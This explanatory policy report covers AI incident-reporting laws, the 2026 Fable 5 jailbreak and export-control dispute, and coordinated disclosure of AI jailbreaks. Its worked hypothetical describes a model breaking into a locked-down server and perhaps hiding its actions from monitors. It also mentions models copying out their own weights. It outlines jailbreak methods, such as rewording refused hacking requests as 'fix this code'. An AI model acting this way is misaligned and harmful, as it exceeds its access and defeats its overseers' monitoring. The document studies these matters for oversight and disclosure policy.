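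The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

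Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The duties on developers began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither state law gives the government body that receives developers' information a comparable power over a model's release.

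The table compares the main routes. For the testing arrangements, "reports" means giving access to a model.

| Route | Who reports | Trigger | Is suspicion enough? | Deadline | Who sees it | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Companies that have signed | A planned test | No finding needed | By agreement | CAISI | Test before and after release |
| US order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | A model that may be "covered" | No finding needed | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | NSA and other agencies | Test, designate the model, help choose partners |
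| UK AISI | Companies that agree | A planned test | No finding needed | By agreement | Named staff | Test and give feedback |
| California, incidents | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Unclear: the developer must have "discovered" it | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | Review it and pass it to other officials |
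| California, internal use | Large frontier developers | An assessment of catastrophic risk | Yes, if the developer has assessed it | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Staff of the same office who need to know | No specific action set out |
| New York, incidents (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Yes, a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | New state office, or a suitable authority in an emergency | Pass it on, make further rules |
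| EU, model report | Signatories of the code | Placing a model on the EU market | Yes, as part of the risk assessment | Before release, with a short extension possible | AI Office | Ask for more, evaluate, restrict or recall |
| EU, serious incidents | Providers of systemic-risk models | Serious harm or a serious security breach | Yes, about the model's role | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same |

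### An ambiguous sign during internal use

Suppose staff at a large developer are using an unreleased model above both computing thresholds. On 7 December 2026, they find signs in the logs that it got into a locked-down server during an ordinary coding task. It may have exploited an unknown flaw, or someone may have left the server open. The staff can't reproduce the event, and it affected nothing outside the company. The developer plans to release the model to selected American partners on 1 March and to the public, including users in the EU, on 1 April.

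The developer would not have to report an incident to California, even if its staff proved that the model had found a new flaw, because nobody has been hurt and a dangerous ability is not an incident by itself. It might have to report one if the staff learned that the model had hidden its actions from their monitors. They would then have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and if it did, they would have 15 days to report it.

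New York's more demanding standard would make no difference in January. A developer has to report an incident when it reasonably believes one has occurred, but here the doubt is about what the model can do. For the same reason, the EU's incident rules would not apply unless the event turned out to be a serious security breach. The company should already have notified the Commission that the model exists, but it would not have had to mention the server.

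A government is most likely to find out about the event through California's internal-use summary. If the company sent its last summary on 1 December and keeps to a three-month schedule, the next is due around 1 March, 12 weeks after the event. But the company has to summarise only assessments of catastrophic risk, so if staff record the event as a configuration error and never assess it, the company may have nothing to send. The law makes this harder by requiring large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess risks from internal use, and by penalising those that don't follow it. An outsider would still have to learn of the event to know that the company had broken its own rules.

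The company could offer the model to CAISI or UK AISI at any time, and under the June order federal officials might get access from 30 January. They might then discover the hacking ability in their own tests. The order would not require anyone to tell them about the server, which would help them decide where to look. The EU model report would be due by 1 April and should include the event if it affects the company's assessment of the risk.

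A law that required developers to report every ambiguous sign would probably not help much. Developers collect huge numbers of transcripts, most of the oddities in them will turn out to mean nothing, and officials would struggle to find the important ones. A narrower rule could require a company to send the government a short notice when it responds to a sign by blocking internal use of a model, or by applying protections because it can't rule out that the model has crossed a threshold. That rule would have covered both Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's August finding about Astra. But it could discourage companies from taking such precautions, so the notice would need to be easy to file and carry no automatic penalty.

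### How governments keep submissions confidential

The laws tightly restrict access to these submissions because a report on how a model broke into a server could help someone repeat the attack, and because developers will write more candidly if competitors can't read their reports. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from its public-records law. Its Office of Emergency Services must limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

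The office and the state's attorney general may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The law doesn't explicitly permit them to share internal-use summaries in this way. These summaries are the documents most likely to contain an early warning, but they may stay within an emergency-management office that the law doesn't require to have anyone who can judge them.

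The June federal order calls for nondisclosure terms and for protection against hackers and untrustworthy insiders. Axios reported that the framework requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. These measures mainly protect the model itself. They make sense for a system with advanced hacking skills, since a leak from the government could cause the harm that the review is meant to prevent.

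The public will get much less. From 2027, California must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes a similar report in New York, starting in 2028. Officials may have to leave out most of the detail to keep companies anonymous, because so few train models of this size. California's report also won't cover the internal-use summaries.

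The documents developers publish themselves may be more informative. California lets developers remove text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. Testing continued. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

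### The unpublished red-teaming study of 2024

A US government study went unpublished before any of these rules existed. In autumn 2024, outside testers attacked AI systems at an exercise held alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the organisers' government partner only as "undisclosed". The paper also covers a related virtual exercise that autumn for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI.

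One of the testers wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, that the group's report on the weaknesses it found and exploited never came out. WIRED made the story public in August 2025. The tester noted that the report had been due in January 2025, the month the administration changed, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. The timing makes a political reason plausible but is only circumstantial evidence, and government reports also stall for more ordinary reasons.

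The exercise used models that were already in production, so keeping the report private left people who relied on them without information that could have helped protect them. Some of that information appeared about a year after the testing, in the organisers' paper on the exercise's design and findings. The new state laws would not have made the report public sooner. They require developers to tell the government about certain dangers, and the annual reports they require officials to write cover what developers, employees and the public submit, not the government's own tests.

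## What happened when a government acted on an unpublished report?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it took both models offline for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for three days, but the evidence against it was unpublished, so customers who were already using it could not check the reason they lost access. They got it back 19 days after the order.

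### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to trusted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5's classifiers blocked most questions about hacking and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Uren (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given every user the abilities of Mythos 5.

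Nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. But on launch day Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, wrote that the institute had needed only a few hours to build a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the institute could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the institute called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

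Amazon's researchers then found another bypass. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had reason not to raise a false alarm. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House on Thursday 11 June in response to a government request for feedback, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

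On Friday a group of senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

### Two accounts of the same day

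The government and Anthropic disagree about much of what happened. The government's version comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously to Politico, Axios and Fox Business. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the harshest account. Anthropic published its own version that night, and people close to the company added details later.

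| | US officials | Anthropic and people close to it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Made clear that the release would be the first test of the June executive order on voluntary testing | Told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection | UK AISI disclosed its partial jailbreak on launch day |
| Friday's calls | Spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model | Had 90 minutes to comply and no details of the threat | None, since the calls were private |
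| The bypass | Serious; the National Security Agency (NSA) looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof" | Narrow; it revealed only minor flaws that other public models also find | The one outside expert known to have read Amazon's report agrees with Anthropic |
| Other warnings | Several more companies raised concerns | Knew of one potential jailbreak shared with the government | News reports do not name the other companies or describe what they found |

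On either version, officials wanted Fable 5 down that afternoon and Anthropic left it up until the letter arrived.

Anthropic's account dominated the first few days because it was the only detailed one in public. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. In it, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not describe the bypass or explain why it made that risk worse. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government.

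### What the Amazon report showed

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, is apparently the only outside expert to have read the report. Anthropic gave it to her and asked for her opinion. She explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for weaknesses in open-source code with known flaws and in new code with planted flaws. When Fable 5 declined, the researchers told the models to "fix this code" instead. They then turned the answers, in several manual steps, into scripts that check whether the repairs work.

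Moussouris did not think this was a bypass, because people who defend software need this kind of help every day. The disagreement is about whether the request Fable 5 first refused was dangerous. If it was, the researchers had obtained dangerous help by rewording it, and if it wasn't, they had only got round an overcautious filter.

Anthropic took the second view. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it explained that it had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A minor jailbreak gets through this "safety margin" without reaching the harmful behaviour behind it, and Anthropic put Amazon's technique in that category. But Anthropic had set the margin itself, so its classification was not independent. The post also disclosed, as Anthropic's first statement had not, that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how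 to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic therefore gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. By the test of marginal risk described earlier, the report was poor evidence that Fable 5 had given anyone a new ability.

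CAISI instead tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had paused its public reports that month, so Anthropic's account is the only public source for this verdict.

### The fix and the terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to the technique Amazon described and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block others. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would make the model worse for defenders, and after the release she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

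The fix seems to have given little or no protection, because when the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. An attacker could apparently still get what the Amazon researchers got, and users lost some of Fable 5's help with everyday programming.

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He cited "significant progress" in the talks but reserved the right to change the scope of the controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

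Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to devote staff and computing power to joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Few of these promises concern the flaw that Amazon found. They give the government more influence over future releases, which may have mattered more to officials than the classifier did.

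### The disputed legal authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. Commerce had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He also relied on Commerce regulations that let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

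The main difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not count as exporting it, because the user never receives the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued opinions treating remote access to cloud software as outside the rules. Companies have relied on those opinions since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not.

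Commerce could answer that access to a model is as good to a rival as a copy, because the rival can train its own model on the answers it collects (distillation). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

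Lutnick's order was also much broader than the danger he cited. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but he barred every foreign national, including people from allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Rozenshtein still thought the government's claim of authority was plausible. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer might be a controlled export if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. That argument supports controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

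Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the company no longer had a ban to overturn. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through a review by other departments and had not needed one.

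### Was the order reasonable on what officials knew that day?

The case for acting was stronger than many critics acknowledged. The Center for AI Safety noted in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that Anthropic had decided the model was too dangerous to release publicly without strong safeguards. Any sign that the safeguards could fail therefore pointed to a danger the company already recognised. The warning came from a technically skilled investor in Anthropic, and UK AISI had publicly reported partial success against the same safeguards. Because Anthropic ran Fable 5 on its own computers, it could switch the model off and on again. A mistaken pause would interrupt service for a few days, but without a pause, a foreign intelligence service might break into a network that weekend and keep what it stole.

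On this evidence, officials could reasonably ask for a pause of a day or two while experts checked the report. The order they issued is much harder to justify. Anthropic had told them that other models could do the same thing, and they could have checked this claim because anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could repeat the tasks. Anthropic had made such a comparison by that evening. The NSA may have confirmed that the technique worked, but that would not show whether it gave a foreign spy anything new. Repeating the tasks on other models would have taken far less time than the two-week test in the earlier worked example, and the order kept the model offline for more than two weeks.

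The order also covered Mythos 5, which by design lacked most of the safeguards that Amazon had found a way round in Fable 5. Anthropic relied instead on choosing which organisations could use it. Nothing in the report suggested that those organisations had become less trustworthy. Taking the model from them stopped some defensive work for two weeks. Outside the United States, the British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight to a model they were using for research.

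Lutnick also did not describe the flaw to Anthropic or state any conditions for lifting the ban. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked him whether the company had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order, and what would lead Commerce to rescind it.

Anthropic could have handled the day better too. It argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to force a withdrawal. This is a good objection to a permanent rule, but Anthropic could have taken Fable 5 down for a weekend without accepting that rule. In February, it had kept Mythos Preview from its own staff for 24 hours because of signs the company could not yet interpret. A public pause would have been far more disruptive, since Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions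 of people. Even so, Politico reported that officials who had heard Amodei compare the dangers of AI to a nuclear bomb were baffled that he would not agree to a pause.

### Did later evidence support the order?

The evidence published since June does not support the reason officials gave. Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws in Amazon's report and write the exploit demonstration, so barring foreigners from Fable 5 could not have kept that ability from Chinese military intelligence. However, Anthropic did the retesting itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so the letter is better evidence that defenders valued the model than that the bypass was harmless.

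The largest gap concerns the other companies' warnings. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If any of them had, the retesting of Amazon's report would not address that finding. But Anthropic said on 30 June that no reported jailbreak had done more than enter the safety margin, and officials have published nothing that contradicts this.

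Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. CAISI's only publicly known conclusion is a favourable one about both the old and new safeguards. It may also have given officials a more worrying assessment of the model itself, but no such assessment is public.

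Another explanation would make Amazon's report less important. An administration official told Axios that models at or above the level of Mythos needed to go through the government until the government's own national-security systems were "hardened enough". Under that policy, the model's abilities were the danger, whether or not anyone had found a bypass, so retesting one technique would not remove it. But officials knew about those abilities before 9 June, and people close to Anthropic say the officials did not object to the launch.

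The decision to lift the controls does not show that officials had changed their minds about their judgment in June. Lutnick referred to the risks the models "now presented", which is compatible with Anthropic having fixed a real danger. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. UK AISI's partial jailbreak suggests more strongly than Amazon's report does that someone might eventually have broken the safeguards more seriously. The institute had disclosed that work before officials acted, but they have not said that it was their reason.

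### Was the motive political?

Anthropic and the administration were already in open conflict. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, questioned whether the administration's concerns were objective, citing its "hostility toward Anthropic", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's blacklisting had violated the company's constitutional rights. The ruling shows how badly part of the government had treated Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why Lutnick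 acted, because it concerned a different department's decision.

There is also evidence against a political motive. The warning started with a company that wanted Anthropic to succeed, and the government lifted the controls in less than three weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the order had nothing to do with the earlier feuds. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

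Officials' remarks suggest a motive somewhere between the two. They complained repeatedly about Anthropic's attitude. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the main issue was the company's "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In September, Lutnick explained why he now trusted the company, according to *Lutnick* (2026) in Axios: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." A developer's unwillingness to act matters because an unfixed flaw stays dangerous for longer. But it does not make the flaw more serious, and a government that treats resistance as evidence of danger may punish a company whose objections are correct.

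### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI let officials restrict a model in a different way. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that on 24 June Sam Altman told staff the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 partners. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, was vaguer than Altman's statement, saying only that OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with the government.

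Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the restriction on GPT-5.6 showed the government was not singling Anthropic out. The restriction does weaken the political explanation, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. But the government treated OpenAI much more mildly. OpenAI knew about the restriction before launch and could plan for it, its customers lost nothing they already had, and foreign nationals did not face a blanket ban. The wait between the limited release and the public one on 9 July was also shorter, at 13 days. The government may have learned from Fable 5 that holding a model back is easier than recalling it.

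OpenAI complied but said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, now warned that restricting access to the best American models would depart from the pro-innovation strategy Trump had set out a year earlier, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The government's reasons were even less visible than in June. With Fable 5, outsiders knew that a specific report existed, and one of them had read it, but no official has pointed to any particular finding about GPT-5.6. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and a source then told Axios that the company had a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide on releases, according to Axios's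 *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products in an evening. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. In a US Senate letter (2026) dated 3 August, five senators accepted that the concerns behind both restrictions may have been real. They asked for the standards the administration had applied and for a way for companies to appeal. An informal request is harder to appeal than an order. Legion LegalTech could take Lutnick's letter to court, but a customer left off OpenAI's list had no government decision to challenge.

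## Who should be told before the public?

OpenAI's short list of partners for GPT-5.6 was one way to handle safety findings that are dangerous to share widely. Publishing such a finding in full helps defenders fix the problem, but it also shows attackers how to exploit it. If attackers can act within hours and defenders need weeks, full publication can do harm even when the finding is accurate.

### True information that does harm

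In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) used the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when someone spreads true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the types he identified. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, an idea hazard comes from a general idea alone, and an attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something already known.

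OpenAI's finding that Astra had discovered two new software flaws could have created any of these hazards. The code for a working attack would be a data hazard. An outline of the method might be an idea hazard, because a skilled attacker could work out the rest, and attackers could learn where to look from the name of the affected program alone. OpenAI withheld all of this but disclosed that Astra had found and used two flaws. The public learned something important about the model, and attackers gained very little. Developers can usually choose how much detail to publish, and they can often safely announce that a danger exists long before they can safely release the details.

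The choice is harder when several people hold the same finding and any one of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that if each of them acts on personal judgment, someone will act more often than is best for everyone, even if they all have good intentions. Suppose that publishing a finding would do harm, and that ten research groups hold it. Each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one group publishes is

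1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

Each group is right 95% of the time, yet the finding gets out about 40% of the time, because the most optimistic group decides for all of them. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Requiring a second group to agree would cut the chance of a harmful release to about 9%. But stricter rules are more likely to block useful publications. If all ten groups must agree, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the rule will block a useful publication 40% of the time. These figures also assume that the groups make mistakes independently. Ten groups that have all read the same misleading test report will tend to make the same mistake, so asking more of them adds little protection.

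Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages people in this position from acting alone. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, disputes that the effect is generally harmful. The tobacco industry supports the essay's view, since a company scientist who broke with the group and published the research on smoking would have done a great deal of good. The case for conformity is strongest when the others in the group would bear the harm of a mistaken release and have no interest in hiding the finding. A developer's own employees tend to have such an interest.

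### The bird flu papers of 2011–2012

In 2011, biologists argued publicly about whether to withhold details of research on H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September, so what remained secret was mainly the exact mutations and the method of producing them.

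In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals Science and Nature publish the general conclusions and leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. Officials would meanwhile set up a way to give the full papers to scientists and health agencies with a good reason to see them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers began a 60-day pause on such experiments that ended up lasting about a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of flu specialists, favoured eventually publishing the papers in full.

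The board reversed its advice at the end of March. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, and both appeared by the end of June.

Part of the reason was better evidence. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board concluded that neither paper would immediately help someone cause harm. Its members also heard that health agencies could use the mutations to watch for dangerous strains in birds. The other reason was that nobody had managed to set up the restricted sharing, because export controls and freedom-of-information law made it hard to send the details to selected scientists around the world and keep them from everyone else. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the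 result it did.

The delay was useful in that it gave the board time to correct its idea of how deadly the virus was. But the original advice assumed that health agencies would get the details before the public, and without a working system for sharing them, the agencies had to wait too.

### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Software security has had such a system for decades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, trace it to 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began taking reports of flaws and arranging repairs among the companies affected. They describe it as a compromise that researchers and software companies reached only after a long struggle. A typical case goes like this:

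1. The researcher privately reports the flaw to the company or volunteers who maintain the software, with enough detail for them to reproduce it.
2. The maintainers confirm that the flaw is real and work out which versions have it.
3. They write a fix. If other products share the faulty code, the researcher or a coordinator tells their makers as well.
4. A deadline runs from the first report. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives maintainers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.
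5. The researcher publishes the details. If the fix was ready in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it.

The deadline gives the maintainers a reason to hurry, since a company that could keep a flaw secret forever might never pay anyone to fix it. But the researcher will sometimes publish a flaw before it is fixed. Project Zero accepts that risk because an attacker may have already found the same flaw, in which case keeping it secret protects only the attacker and the company's reputation.

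In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, while keeping the technical details private. This creates a small risk of drawing attackers' attention to the product, but it lets people who depend on the product ask its maker how it is responding.

### Why flaws in AI models are harder to report

A software flaw usually has one owner, but a jailbreak may work on models from several companies, so a researcher who tells only one of them leaves the others exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Keeping one combination secret achieves less when an attacker could assemble another from the same techniques.

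It is also less clear when a jailbreak has been fixed. A developer can block one prompt and leave the model open to a reworded version. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Repairs can still be useful. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, blocked one technique in over 99% of cases. But a 90-day deadline works best when everyone can agree whether the maintainers have met it.

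A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can add a safeguard for every user at once, whereas software makers often have to wait for users to install a fix. An embargo on a jailbreak of a hosted model could therefore be quite short. If the developer has published the model's weights, people can keep using the old version indefinitely, so no embargo will be long enough for every copy to be fixed.

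Some findings concern a dangerous capability in a model that is working as designed. When a test shows that a model can break into well-defended networks, everyone who runs a network is at risk, and no researcher could warn them all privately. The nearest equivalent to a patch is for defenders to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get a similar model, and they may need the model itself to do it.

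The channels for reporting jailbreaks are poor even where the developer is easy to identify. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route in August 2026. For jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both used bounty programmes that required researchers to be accepted first and to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had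 given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Companies may have a legal reason to stay quiet, since a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think developers have an incentive to play down how serious outsiders' findings are. Both would benefit from better reporting channels, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. The unanswered report is still a strong example of the problem.

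Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking is much closer to the way software vulnerabilities are disclosed. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for submissions. The company had obvious reasons to open the programme after the June shutdown.

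Some of the difference between the two programmes is defensible. The details of a software flaw are mostly harmless once users have installed a fix, but instructions for a chemical weapon stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore let nondisclosure agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, so that the public could learn that the danger had existed. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers at any time.

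In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues made a broader proposal covering all kinds of flaws in general-purpose AI. They called for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for passing each report to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to pass reports on. It would grade each jailbreak, alert all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and later publish how long each company took to respond. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI into CERT's existing process.

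A clearinghouse would reduce the unilateralist's curse by giving researchers somewhere other than social media to take a finding. But it would also hold many working jailbreaks in one place, making it a target for theft by criminals and foreign intelligence services. It could limit that danger by deleting full prompts once the affected companies had them.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

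Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced the model and Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to secure their software. It withheld the model from everyone else, along with the details of nearly all the flaws the model had found, because maintainers had repaired fewer than 1% of them. For some of these flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. Once the document is released, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had written the document by April.

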